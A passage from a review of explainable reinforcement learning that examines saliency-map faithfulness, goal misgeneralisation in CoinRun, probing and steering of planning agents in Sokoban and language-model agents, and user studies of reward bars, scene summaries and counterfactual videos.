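Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, first looked at how other researchers used saliency maps. They collected 46 claims about agents from 11 papers, out of a set of 90, that offered saliency maps as evidence. In all 46, the researchers took the bright regions to be the agent's focus, and in 40 they went on to explain its behaviour. The researchers ran further experiments for only 3 claims, and one of those experiments was just more saliency maps. Some claims were untestable. One was that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it is hard to think of an observation that would disprove this.

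Atrey and colleagues therefore proposed a standard form for such claims, in which certain objects are salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. Their first example comes from Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. Agents often open a tunnel through the wall, and the tunnel is bright on the saliency map. In the standard form, the popular reading is that the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to recognise a half-finished tunnel, and so it moves the paddle to aim the ball there.

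To test this, they changed the game itself using Toybox, a version of the Atari games with adjustable settings. Toybox let them move bricks or enemies and then draw a normal frame. Blurring part of a frame would instead produce an image that the game could never show, and nobody knows how the network ought to respond to such an image. They made three kinds of saliency map for each altered game.

- **The tunnel in Breakout.** Sliding all the bricks sideways leaves the tunnel intact, so an agent that recognises tunnels should produce a similar map. But the tunnel became dimmer when the bricks moved left and brighter when they moved right. Moving the ball and paddle across as well did not restore the pattern.
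- **The score in Amidar.** In this game, which resembles Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as bright as the player. The hypothesis was that the agent used the score to find its way around the board. Atrey and colleagues reset the score at intervals, randomised it, froze it or made it count down from 3,000. The agent did worse, by an amount that depended on the change, but the score stayed about as bright as before.
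- **The enemies in Amidar.** Enemies seemed to become brighter as they approached the player. Over 1,000 frames, the correlations between distance and brightness were weak and differed in sign from one enemy to the next. Moving the enemies closer or further away made almost no difference.

None of the three hypotheses survived. Atrey and colleagues chose them by watching their own agents for popular or unusual behaviour, so the result doesn't show that all 46 published claims were wrong. The tunnel and enemy tests also measured whether the map's brightness changed as expected, not whether the paddle or the player moved differently, so an agent might aim at tunnels and still produce an uneven map. In the score test, the map correctly marked the score as important, since tampering with the score hurt the agent, but it didn't indicate which changes would do the most harm. Atrey and colleagues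 concluded that saliency maps are useful for generating hypotheses but can't establish them.

### Measuring whether a map is faithful

Maps mislead partly because many of them don't separate effects on the chosen action from effects on the alternatives. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the chess program Stockfish plays a bishop move that traps a rook and a queen. White's own queen plays no part in the trap, but removing it changes the value of every move, so older methods mark it as important. The paper's method, SARFA, marks a piece only if removing it makes the chosen move less attractive relative to the others, without much affecting how the others compare with each other. On 100 chess puzzles, SARFA matched the pieces that three strong players considered important more closely than two older methods did.

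An explanation can agree with strong players and still be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't match what produced the agent's behaviour. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* tests faithfulness directly, using 1,000 states from each of four games. One test replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. A map that reflects what the agent learned should then change a great deal. The blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues did badly because randomising the output layer, which has the greatest influence on the decision, changed its maps comparatively little. Scoring only the chosen action largely fixed this.

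The other test starts with a completely hidden frame and uncovers 84 pixels at a time, beginning with the brightest on the map. At each step, the researchers measured how much better the network rated its original action than the state as a whole. If the map has picked out the right pixels, this advantage should rise early, which gives a larger area under the curve. These are the average areas for Pac-Man:

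| Method | Hidden pixels are black | Hidden pixels are random noise |
|---|---|---|
| SARFA | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| Covering with black patches | 1.23 | −0.52 |
| Blurring | 0.15 | −0.03 |
| Random map | 0.06 | −0.22 |

SARFA was by far the best of these methods when the hidden pixels were black, and worse than a random map when they were noise. The maps in its row came from blacking out parts of the frame. When the researchers blurred those parts instead, the score on the noise test rose to 1.12, and the score on the black test fell to about the level of a random map. No method did well on every version of the test. How much the lorry mattered may therefore depend on what replaces it.

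*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, notes that tests that alter regions of an image are still sensitive to the size of those regions and to what replaces them. In reinforcement learning, *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found only two earlier studies that had moved towards analysing saliency maps quantitatively and systematically. Most researchers still use the maps for exploratory analysis.

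### What the CoinRun agent saw

A more detailed account of perception can predict behaviour better. In the game CoinRun, a character starts at the left end of a level, dodges buzzsaws and enemies, and collects a coin at the right end. For *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) trained an agent on the game for about 2 billion steps. The agent has no memory and sees one small image at a time. Its actor picks the actions, and its critic estimates future reward. The coin is the only reward, so the critic's estimate is roughly the probability of finishing the level.

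Hilton and colleagues examined a layer in the middle of the network and grouped its activity into a few features. Some responded to recognisable objects, such as coins, buzzsaws and enemies moving in one direction. They then calculated how much each feature raised or lowered the critic's estimate. This explained some odd changes in the estimate, such as a jump from 95 to 98 per cent when the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. The agent failed about one level in 200, and the researchers could usually work out why. In one case, a moving enemy had hidden a buzzsaw until the agent could no longer avoid it.

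They also tested whether one of the features really detects buzzsaws. If it does, removing its influence should make the agent run into buzzsaws and change little else. They edited the network's weights by hand to remove that influence and ran the agent on 10,000 levels. Failures due to buzzsaws rose from 0.37 to 12.76 per cent of levels, while failures due to enemies did not increase. But the original agent hit buzzsaws in 32.2 per cent of levels when the buzzsaws were invisible, so the edited agent must still have had other ways of detecting them that the explanation had missed.

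The features may have been readable only because the training levels varied. Hilton and colleagues trained further agents on between 100 and 100,000 different levels, and two of the researchers judged how many features made sense. On average, they accepted about 20 per cent of the features for agents trained on 100 levels and 84 per cent for those trained on 100,000. These judgements were subjective, and the researchers call the link between variety and readability highly unproven. The coin's position did not vary, because it was at the end of every level.

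### What happened when the coin moved

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on ordinary CoinRun levels and then put the coin in random places. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, which means that an agent in a new environment keeps its skills but appears to pursue something other than the reward it was trained on.

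Their formal definition compares two explanations of the agent's path $\tau$. One is that an agent pursuing some reward produced it, with probability $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$. The other is that a "device" did, meaning a fixed rule for reacting to observations with no goal behind it, with probability $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent earns little reward in the new environment but, on average,

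$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$$

They checked this on scripted paths through a small grid. Paths that led efficiently to the goal's old location counted as goal-directed, while paths that mostly wandered at random did not. The calculation is impractical in large environments, so for CoinRun they watched the agents' behaviour instead.

"Run to the end" could still mean either keep moving right or get to the final wall. To test which the agent had learned, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent went straight through all 114 times it reached the wall, so the actor had learned to move right. The critic had learned something different, because its value estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin had been in training. Across 950 images, the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference to that estimate.

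Much of Hilton and colleagues' account concerned the critic, but even a perfect explanation of what the critic values might not predict the actor's behaviour. This particular problem cannot arise in a deep Q-network, because the agent acts directly on its Q-values.

The two studies trained different networks. Hilton and colleagues trained a small one on the original version of CoinRun, and Langosco and colleagues trained theirs for a tenth as long on the slightly different version in the Procgen collection of games. But members of the second team also tested the network that Hilton and colleagues had published, and it ignored the moved coin too. The test levels also lacked the small squares that had shown the network its speed during training, so the coin's position was not the only change.

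An account of the agent's vision could have raised suspicion of the problem. When Langosco and colleagues made saliency maps of their critic, the end wall was at least as bright as the coin. But they write that from these maps alone they could tell only that the wall seemed more important and that the coin might still matter somewhat. An agent whose goal is to get coins and one whose goal is to go right behave differently only once the environment changes, as with the cars rewarded for speed and for being in the left lane.

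Adding the reward to an explanation of the network could have made the prediction worse. Suppose an engineer knows that the network detects coins and that the agent was rewarded only for collecting them. Both facts are true, and together they suggest that the agent goes after coins. The engineer also needs to know that every training level had its coin at the right-hand end. An explanation that covers several parts of the loop can still give the wrong prediction if it omits the conditions under which the agent learned.

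Varying those conditions by placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah, Varma and colleagues reproduced the original failure in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that training with coins spread over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

### Reading and changing an agent's plans

More recent work looks inside the network for activity that indicates what the agent will do, then changes that activity to check. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), an early example, identifies 11 channels, or grids of internal activity laid out like an image, that track the cheese in a maze. Editing these channels sent the agent towards other squares. Moving the cheese itself worked better, so the network must have had other ways of tracking the cheese that the researchers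 had not found.

The most thorough studies use Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) investigated whether an agent with no built-in model of the game still planned ahead.

1. They trained simple linear classifiers, called probes, to read the agent's future from its internal activity. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would step there again and from which direction. Another predicted whether a box would leave the square and which way it would go. Both did far better than probes that saw only the board.
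2. They followed these predictions over time. Routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the agent sometimes dropped a route that turned out to be blocked. Making the agent wait for five steps before its first move improved the plans.
3. They altered the plans. Each probe has a direction $w_k$ in the network's activity for every answer $k$, such as "left" or "never". Adding it at a square, $g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$, should make the network treat that answer as part of its plan.

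For the last step, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. By editing one of the network's three layers, they made the agent take the long route in 90 to 99 per cent of attempts, depending on the layer, and push a box along the long route in 56 to 81 per cent. Edits using directions from untrained probes succeeded in at most 34 per cent of attempts on average. In this case the explanation predicted behaviour, including behaviour that the agent would not otherwise have shown. The levels were handmade, but *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports causal tests on about 24,000 data points from difficult standard levels.

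Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then worked out much of how such a network builds its plans. They found that 59 of its 96 channels store routes. For instance, high activity at a square in a "right" channel means a box there will go right. Erasing what these 59 channels carried over from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent. Erasing it in the other 37 channels reduced the share by 10.5 per cent, while erasing it in 37 randomly chosen route channels reduced it by 41.3 per cent.

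The connections between the channels encode how each move changes a position, so they amount to part of a learned model of the transition dynamics. They extend a route one square at a time. When the route meets an obstacle, negative activity travels back along it and erases the last few steps, so that another route can take over. Taufeeque and colleagues used this account to choose an intervention, strengthening the route-extending connections by a factor of 1.4. This enabled the agent, which had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, to solve a 40 by 40 level. Four other separately trained networks had similar channels and connections.

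This explanation comes closer to covering the whole loop than any saliency map does, because it connects what the agent has learned about its environment with its plan, and the plan with its next action. But Sokoban makes such an explanation unusually easy, because the rules are simple, nothing happens at random, and the network's internal grid lines up with the board. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in one other game and one other type of network, but they leave open whether agents in general learn to plan.

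### Agents built on language models

*Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) applied similar methods to three language models that navigated small grids and shopped on a simulated website. The researchers trained probes to identify the best available action from each model's internal activity. The probes were often right when the model chose a worse action. In the grids, this happened in 34 to 58 per cent of states, depending on the model, while the reverse happened in less than 2 per cent.

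Steering the models along the probe's direction had weak and inconsistent effects, unlike in Sokoban. Luo and colleagues had more success with a different direction, which they estimated from how a model's activity changes when the values of its options differ. Steering along it raised the largest model's average shopping score from 0.358 to 0.452, on a scale from 0 to 1. A probe can thus find accurate information about an action's value that the agent barely uses when choosing. Anyone who relied on the decoded values to explain these models would often have predicted the wrong action.

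*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests two parts of the loop together. It decodes the model's internal map of a grid, then judges the model's moves against that map instead of the real grid. This helps to distinguish an agent that plans badly from one that plans sensibly with a faulty map, a difference that behaviour alone may not reveal.

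These methods are still far from explaining the behaviour of a self-driving car in traffic. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) notes that most successful explanations of this kind concern narrow tasks with fixed inputs. The newer tests alter the network's internal activity instead of a picture, which gives much better evidence about causes than the older saliency tests did. But they require access to the network, a good guess about what to look for and, usually, a simulator to check it.

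These tests also measure how well an explanation fits an agent, without involving the person meant to use the explanation. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels by hand and could not make sense of 21 of them. They could use their explanation to control the agent, but they did not test whether a newcomer who studied the explanation would predict the agent's next move better than someone who had only watched it play.

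## Experiments with people: attention combined with rewards or behaviour

Two experiments gave people saliency maps together with a second kind of explanation, reward bars in one and a strategy summary in the other. Both also included groups that did not see the maps, so they offer some evidence on whether explaining another part of the loop helps.

### Saliency maps and reward bars in a tank game

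In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues recruited 124 people at Oregon State University, excluding computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course. They built their own strategy game because people watching a commercial one such as StarCraft II easily miss the decisions that matter. The agent controls a tank in the middle of four quadrants and must attack one of the objects around it. It gains points for damage to enemies and loses points for damage to itself or its friends. After destroying something, the tank moves to a new map with its remaining health.

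Everyone worked through the same 14 decisions. At each one, they clicked on the object they expected the agent to attack and wrote down why. Only then did they see what the agent did, so an explanation could help them only with later decisions. There were four groups of 30 to 32 people:

- The control group saw the agent's action and the score, with no explanation.
- The saliency group also saw a row of five maps, for health, size, friend or enemy, fort or city, and tanks. To make them, the researchers altered one property of one object at a time, for example by turning a friend into an enemy, and measured how much the agent's estimate changed.
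- The rewards group saw six bars for each possible action, such as the points expected from damaging enemy forts or from losing friendly ones.
- The last group saw both.

At the end, everyone described in their own words how the agent chose its actions. The fuller report, *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), explains how the team gave each description a mental-model score for how accurate it was. People received 25 points for each of four ideas: the agent acts consistently, maximises its score, attacks enemies rather than friends, and prefers large, healthy targets. Subtler observations added 5 or 10 points, and mistakes subtracted between 2 and 15.

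People given both explanations scored significantly higher than the control group (p = 0.005). The published statistics imply a substantial gap of about 23 points, or three quarters of a standard deviation. Neither explanation alone produced a significant improvement over the control.

This doesn't establish that both explanations are better than one. Anderson and colleagues don't report directly testing both explanations against reward bars alone, and two groups can hardly differ even when one has a significant result and the other doesn't. They did compare everyone with reward bars to everyone without them, and the bars helped (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps gave a weaker result (p = 0.086). So the bars probably helped and the maps may have, but someone who already has the bars might gain little from the maps.

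The group with both explanations also had more detailed maps, with four rows linked to the reward bars, while the saliency group had one row for the winning action. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for this difference. Any advantage over the saliency group could therefore come from the bars, the extra maps or the combination of the two.

### What people noticed about the tank

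The written answers suggest that reward bars and saliency maps drew attention to different things. Of the 46 people who mentioned that the agent maximises its score, 36 had seen reward bars. The agent also tended to go on suicide missions when its health was low, and of the 15 people who noticed that it behaved differently when it was about to die, 10 had seen saliency maps.

The most interesting observation was that the agent's bars often predicted heavy losses from damage to friends, even for attacks on enemies, although the trained agent never seemed to attack a friend unless it had no other option. The estimates were flawed because the agent had learned with SARSA, a relative of Q-learning that estimates the value of the policy the agent follows while it is still exploring. Exploration included random attacks on friends, and the agent's estimates still allowed for these after training,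 when they had stopped.

Eight people noticed this "paranoia", as the researchers call it. All eight had seen reward bars, though they were only about one in eight of the people who had. The bars showed that the agent expected these losses, but explaining why requires knowing how it was trained.

In the control group, people with at least ten hours' experience of strategy games tended to write better descriptions (a correlation of 0.44). This advantage disappeared among people who had reward bars, with or without maps. Newcomers may have learned from the bars what experienced players could work out for themselves, although the researchers did not set out to test this.

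### Better descriptions, uneven predictions

At three of the 14 decisions, the group with both explanations made the fewest correct predictions and the control group made the most, although a good understanding of the agent should help people predict it. No group improved noticeably over the session.

Anderson and colleagues attribute this to too much information. People had 12 minutes for the first decision and 8 for each of the others. According to their first report, those with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times in the other three groups combined. In a standard workload questionnaire, they also reported more time pressure than the sum of the separate effects of the maps and the bars. People who had reward bars reported significantly higher mental demand than those who had only maps.

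One of the three decisions suggests another reason, which is that someone can understand the agent better in general and still predict a particular decision worse. A person in the control group correctly picked an enemy because it had the lowest health. A person with both explanations picked a different one, partly because they thought the agent attacks enemies with more health. That is right as a general rule and earns points in the final description, but here it led to the wrong target.

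The evidence that both explanations made predictions worse is also weak. With four groups and 14 decisions, each group would come last three or four times by chance. The researchers examined individual decisions qualitatively and did not test whether the differences at these three decisions were significant.

The group with both explanations did best at two other decisions, where the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies. But even this group did no better than the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The reward bars seemed more useful when an enemy tank threatened a friendly city. Many people expected the agent to defend the city, but it ignored enemy tanks unless there was no other enemy to attack. At the hardest of these decisions, 19 people answered correctly, and about two thirds of them had seen reward bars.

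People who had both explanations mostly justified their predictions by the current state of the game. They imagined what the agent's next explanation would look like, for instance which action would have the tallest bar, at about 3 of the 14 decisions on average. In 91 per cent of these cases they imagined only the reward bars, and two people ever imagined bars and maps together. The interface linked each kind of reward to the objects that influenced it, but most people seem to have made little use of this.

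The rewards group cited the current state of the game less often than any other group when justifying predictions, at an average of 9.1 of the 14 decisions compared with 11.6 in the control group. The bars may have drawn attention away from the game map, which was itself useful evidence. At four of the decisions, at least three quarters of the control group predicted correctly without an explanation, so Anderson and colleagues recommend letting people ask for explanations when they need them.

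### Saliency maps on videos of Pac-Man

Huber and colleagues combined saliency maps with strategy summaries. They recruited 133 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, to judge three Pac-Man agents from videos. One agent trained on the normal game score. The second earned rewards only for eating power pills, which turn the ghosts blue and make them edible. The third trained on the normal score with a penalty of 100 for being caught by a ghost.

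Each video contained five scenes. Two of the four groups saw likely scenes, drawn at random from 10,000 steps of play, and the other two saw important scenes chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. Within each pair, one group saw the plain video and the other saw it with saliency maps overlaid in green. No group could see saliency maps alone, because showing a map requires choosing a scene.

People first played Pac-Man and had to pass quizzes on the rules, the videos and, where relevant, the saliency maps. They then did two main tasks.

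1. **Describing the strategy.** For each agent, they wrote a short description and selected up to three objects that mattered most to its strategy. The researchers had fixed the correct answers beforehand. For the power-pill agent, choosing power pills or Pac-Man earned a point each, and any other object cost a point. Pac-Man counted as correct for all three agents because they relied on information about his position.
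2. **Choosing an agent.** For each pair of agents, they chose the one they would want to play on their behalf, with a bonus of 10 cents for picking the one with the higher score. This was meant to measure whether people trusted the right agent, without asking them about trust.

The researchers excluded 5 people from the analysis of the first task and 11 from that of the second because they had not watched the videos attentively enough. These are the average results:

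| | Likely scenes | Likely scenes with saliency | Important scenes | Important scenes with saliency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People assigned | 33 | 34 | 33 | 33 |
| Points for selecting objects | 1.50 | 0.73 | 2.50 | 2.55 |
| Correct choices of agent | 54% | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Satisfaction after the first task (1 to 5) | 3.17 | 3.12 | 3.63 | 3.52 |

Choosing important scenes clearly helped. Huber and colleagues report effect sizes as a rank-biserial correlation, $r$. If every person in one group is paired with every person in the other, $r$ is the share of pairs in which the first person did better minus the share in which they did worse. For selecting objects, important scenes had an effect of $r = 0.34$ without saliency maps (p = 0.008) and $r = 0.58$ with them (p = 0.00003). The second effect means that a randomly chosen person who saw important scenes would do better than one who saw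 likely scenes about 79 per cent of the time, counting ties as half.

Important scenes had a significant effect on the choice of agent when shown without saliency maps ($r = 0.30$, p = 0.014). With the maps, the effect was smaller and not significant ($r = 0.13$, p = 0.18).

Adding saliency maps did not significantly improve either score. The maps made almost no difference for people who saw important scenes. For those who saw likely scenes, the maps were associated with better choices of agent ($r = 0.21$, p = 0.062) but a lower score for selecting objects. The researchers tested only for improvements, so they did not assess that drop. Their p-value of 0.965 for an improvement corresponds to roughly 0.04 for a decline, which is a reason to take possible harm seriously, though this is one comparison among many.

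The written descriptions provide the strongest evidence for the saliency maps. With important scenes, people who had the maps scored 2.13 on average and people without them scored 1.50 ($r = 0.195$, $p = 0.088$). This p-value again comes from a one-sided test, which checks only for improvement. A two-sided test, which also allows for the maps making descriptions worse, would give a p-value of about 0.18, so the trend is weak.

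It's also unclear what the trend measures. Huber and colleagues found that the gain came mainly from people noticing that the agents paid most attention to the area around Pac-Man, which earned a point for every agent. But the green patches showed exactly this, so some people may just have described the patches. The patches concentrated on that area partly because of the rule Huber and colleagues chose for drawing them.

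### Why people found the maps hard to read

Most people in the saliency groups did not refer to the maps when justifying their answers. Fewer than one in three justifications mentioned the green highlighting in the first task, and the share was lower in the second. Some people said they found the highlighting unhelpful or hard to see.

One difficulty was that the maps moved. To make the maps easier to follow, the researchers used a selective method and faded gradually from one map to the next. Viewers could also pause the video, but they still had to follow the game and the highlighting at the same time.

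Interpreting the highlighting was harder still. In pilot studies, some people thought an agent was good if its attention was spread widely, because it seemed to be taking more into account, when in fact it had not yet learned what was important. If an image classifier highlights a bird's beak, it is fairly obvious that the beak helped to identify the bird. A bright patch near Pac-Man is as ambiguous as the bright lorry on the motorway, because the viewer has to know something about the agent's goals and what it will do next to interpret it.

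Huber and colleagues randomised the network's weights layer by layer and found that the maps depended on what the network had learned but did not distinguish well between actions. Even a viewer with plenty of practice would therefore have struggled to tell from the maps why Pac-Man turned left rather than right.

Experience with AI may still help people use saliency maps. Nineteen people in the study had taken an AI course or done AI research. In the second task, those among them who saw important scenes with saliency maps averaged 2.5 correct choices out of 3, while those who saw the same scenes without maps averaged 1.6. These averages come from only four and five people, so they only weakly suggest that the maps suit developers better than passengers.

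In the later paper *GANterfactual-RL*, some of the same researchers (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) describe saliency maps for agents that play from images as hard for end users to understand. They instead generate a slightly altered frame in which the agent would have acted differently. If Pac-Man takes a detour, but takes the direct route in an altered frame with a ghost removed, the viewer can infer that he was avoiding the ghost. In their user study, this method worked best for analysing the agents' strategies.

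### How much the two studies disagree

The tank game study found a significant benefit from a combination that included saliency maps, while the Pac-Man study found no significant benefit from adding them. The results differ partly because the studies compared different groups. The significant result in the tank game came from comparing people who saw both explanations with people who saw none. In the Pac-Man study, everyone saw some kind of strategy summary, and the test for saliency maps compared people who had them with people who saw the same scenes without them.

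The two studies match most closely on the written descriptions. The statistics from the tank game imply that a random person with saliency maps would outscore one without them about 59 per cent of the time. For Pac-Man with important scenes, the figure is about 60 per cent. Both studies are compatible with a small benefit from the maps, but neither was large enough to establish one.

The remaining differences could still matter. In the tank game, people had several minutes to study still maps of one decision, whereas the Pac-Man maps changed throughout the video. Huber and colleagues also point out that any study of local explanations must choose which states to show. Anderson and colleagues chose their 14 decisions to include both varied and similar situations. In the Pac-Man study, the favourable trend in written descriptions appeared only with important scenes.

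The measure also affects the result. Selecting "ghosts" from a list does not show whether a person thinks the agent chases ghosts or runs from them, while a written description can. Asking people whether an explanation helped them is a much weaker test. In *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024), 63 people saw nine decisions with saliency maps, and over 89 per cent said that the maps helped them understand the agent, but the study did not check whether they had understood it correctly.

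*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) proposes the more objective method of training agents on different goals and asking people which goal each agent was pursuing. The correct answer is the goal used in training, so nobody has to judge written answers. However, an agent may not have learned the goal its designers rewarded, as happened in CoinRun.

### The Pac-Man study as an example of integration

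Qing and colleagues call for multi-part explanations and use the Pac-Man study as their example of how to integrate existing methods. They describe it as merging an explanation of the agent's policy with one of its state, but don't mention how people performed.

The study shows that the two methods can be combined in one video. It also gives some evidence that they are complementary, since important scenes helped people identify the agents' goals and saliency maps helped them notice where the agents' attention was. Huber and colleagues conclude that their results support combining local and global explanations, because the group with both had the highest scores. But almost all of the measured improvement came from choosing better scenes. Compared with the group that saw important scenes alone, the group with both scored 0.05 points higher for selecting objects and about one percentage point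 higher for choosing an agent, and was slightly less satisfied.

Even a clear success would have supported only part of the argument for explaining the whole loop. The videos did not show the rewards the agents expected or their predictions about the ghosts, and viewers had to work out for themselves how the green patches related to the strategy. Huber and colleagues plan to show the summary first, offer saliency maps on request, and add text explaining how to interpret them.

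The tank game study would have been a better example for Qing and colleagues to cite, because it covered both state and reward, linked the two in its interface, and found a significant benefit over no explanation. People with both explanations ran out of time more often than the other groups, and when they imagined the agent's next explanation, they usually thought only of the reward bars.

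## Experiments with people: rewards combined with behaviour or outcomes

Huber and colleagues' saliency maps used green patches to show which parts of the screen influenced an agent, but they didn't show what the agent was trying to gain. Septon and colleagues, three of whom had worked on that study, kept its strategy summaries but replaced the saliency maps with reward bars, which they expected people to find easier to interpret. A later study by some of the same researchers put reward bars next to a video of what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

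### Reward bars on selected scenes

Septon and colleagues ran the same experiment on the simulated motorway and on Pac-Man. The four motorway agents earned different numbers of points for the same behaviour:

| Agent | Changing lane | Speeding up | Right-most lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Citizen | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Fast and Furious | 5 | 8 | 1 |
| Dazed and Confused | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| Basic | 0 | 0 | 15 |

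The three Pac-Man agents differed in whether they most preferred normal pills, power pills or blue ghosts.

For each game, the researchers recruited 164 people through Mechanical Turk. After excluding those who failed an attention check or finished too quickly, they had 127 people for the motorway and 159 for Pac-Man. Each person saw eight scenes per motorway agent or five per Pac-Man agent. Two of the four groups saw important scenes chosen by HIGHLIGHTS (for Pac-Man, by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV), and the other two saw frequent scenes, drawn at random from the agent's play. One group in each pair also saw reward bars. For each pair of reward types, participants then said which one the agent prioritised, or that it was indifferent between them.

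In both games, people with reward bars gave more correct answers than people without them, whichever scenes they saw (p between 0.014 and 0.018 for the motorway, p < 0.001 for Pac-Man). Without bars, important scenes led to more correct answers than frequent ones in Pac-Man (p = 0.002) but not on the motorway. With bars, the choice of scenes made no significant difference in either game.

Septon and colleagues suggest that the combination still helped when an agent's priorities were close together. Their main example is the Fast and Furious agent, which earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lane. Mean success was 0.55 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.41 to 0.69) for people who saw bars on important scenes and 0.44 (0.34 to 0.54) for those who saw bars on frequent scenes. These figures imply a difference of 0.11 with an interval from about −0.06 to 0.28, so chance could easily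 produce such a gap. The four agents and three pairs of rewards also gave about a dozen comparisons in which a gap could have appeared.

The second example is weaker. People had to recognise that one Pac-Man agent valued blue ghosts above normal pills. Of those who saw important scenes with bars, 31 per cent were right, compared with 30 per cent of those who saw important scenes without bars. Random guessing among the three possible answers would be right 33 per cent of the time.

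The experiment also did not test everything the two methods could offer in combination, because nobody saw the bars and the moving car together. People without bars watched short videos that included ten states before and after each selected one. People with bars, including the combined group, saw only a still image of the selected state, because bars take time to read and change from one state to the next. Even so, the bars did better than video, which is impressive.

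### Questions that suited the bars

Septon and colleagues acknowledge that their task may have favoured reward decomposition. They asked participants which reward an agent prioritised, and participants could often answer by finding the tallest bar in the chart, without understanding how the agent drives.

In Pac-Man, the researchers could not infer an agent's preferences from the reward function, because the maze contains so many normal pills that an agent can concentrate on them even though each is worth little. They instead determined the correct answers by watching several full games and looking at the agents' actions and Q-values. The bars also showed Q-values, so people who had them saw some of the evidence used to determine the correct answers.

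The motorway has the opposite problem. The researchers describe those agents' priorities by the size of the rewards, which need not match the height of the bars. Suppose the Dazed and Confused agent changes lane 20 times in an 80-step drive and spends 40 steps in the right-most lane, earning points at each of those steps. It collects 160 points from changing lane and 200 from the right-most lane, even though changing lane has the larger reward. It's not obvious which one the agent "prioritises", so someone who read the bars correctly could choose the wrong answer.

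The motorway bars also left out collisions. They covered only the three positive rewards, not the crash penalty, which was the same for every agent. The experiment therefore does not show whether people can tell a cautious driver from a reckless one, although safety is the main reason Qing and colleagues give for wanting fuller explanations.

### Showing two possible futures

Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, introduced a method called COViz, which shows what the agent did next to what would have followed from another action. It needs a simulator that can return to an earlier state, and it works as follows:

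1. At each step of a simulated drive, find the agent's preferred action and its second-best action.
2. Force the agent to take the second-best action, then let it follow its usual policy. Record the next seven states.
3. Put the simulator back where it was, take the preferred action and continue the drive.
4. When the drive is over, pair each recorded alternative with what actually happened after the same state.

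In the video, the agent's car is green. The alternative appears as a red rectangle that starts on top of the car and moves away as the two futures separate.

The researchers ran 200 drives for each agent and needed to choose a few scenes from them. They scored each state $s_i$ by comparing where the two futures ended:

$$I(s_i) = \left| V(s^{p}_{i+k}) - V(s^{q}_{i+k}) \right|$$

Here $p$ is the actual future, $q$ is the alternative, $k$ is the number of steps (seven in the studies), and $V$ is the agent's estimate of how good a state is. If the overtaking car reaches a state worth 12 and the alternative reaches one worth 9, the score is 3. People saw the four highest-scoring scenes for each agent, with a limit on how much the scenes could overlap.

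Amitai and colleagues had also tried choosing scenes by the gap between Q-values, as HIGHLIGHTS does, but this worked badly. In those scenes, the agent had such a strong incentive to return to its original path that the two futures looked almost the same. Similarly, if the car in the lorry example has to stay in lane for one step and then pulls out, within a few seconds it could be almost where it would have been anyway. The researchers acknowledge this weakness and suggest forcing a sequence of actions instead of a single one.

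COViz adds information that reward bars leave out, because its video shows events that depend on both the policy and the transition dynamics. As with any simulated run, these events may differ from what the agent predicted. A passenger who sees both the reward bars and the video can tell that the car predicted a gain from pulling out and that, in the simulator, it did get past the lorry.

### The two COViz studies

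The researchers tested the combination twice on the simulated motorway, with three agents whose rewards matched those of the Good Citizen, Fast and Furious, and Dazed and Confused agents. People again judged which of two rewards an agent prioritised. In study 1, each of 115 people saw one type of explanation throughout, and a control group saw summaries without bars or alternative futures. In study 2, each of 49 people saw all three types of explanation, each with a different agent.

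| | Summary only | COViz | Reward bars | COViz and bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, study 1 | 31% | 42% | 45% | 64% |
| Correct answers, study 2 | not tested | 40% | 48% | 63% |
| Satisfaction, study 1 (1 to 7) | 5.40 | 4.90 | 5.06 | 5.29 |
| Satisfaction, study 2 (1 to 7) | not tested | 5.16 | 5.06 | 5.04 |

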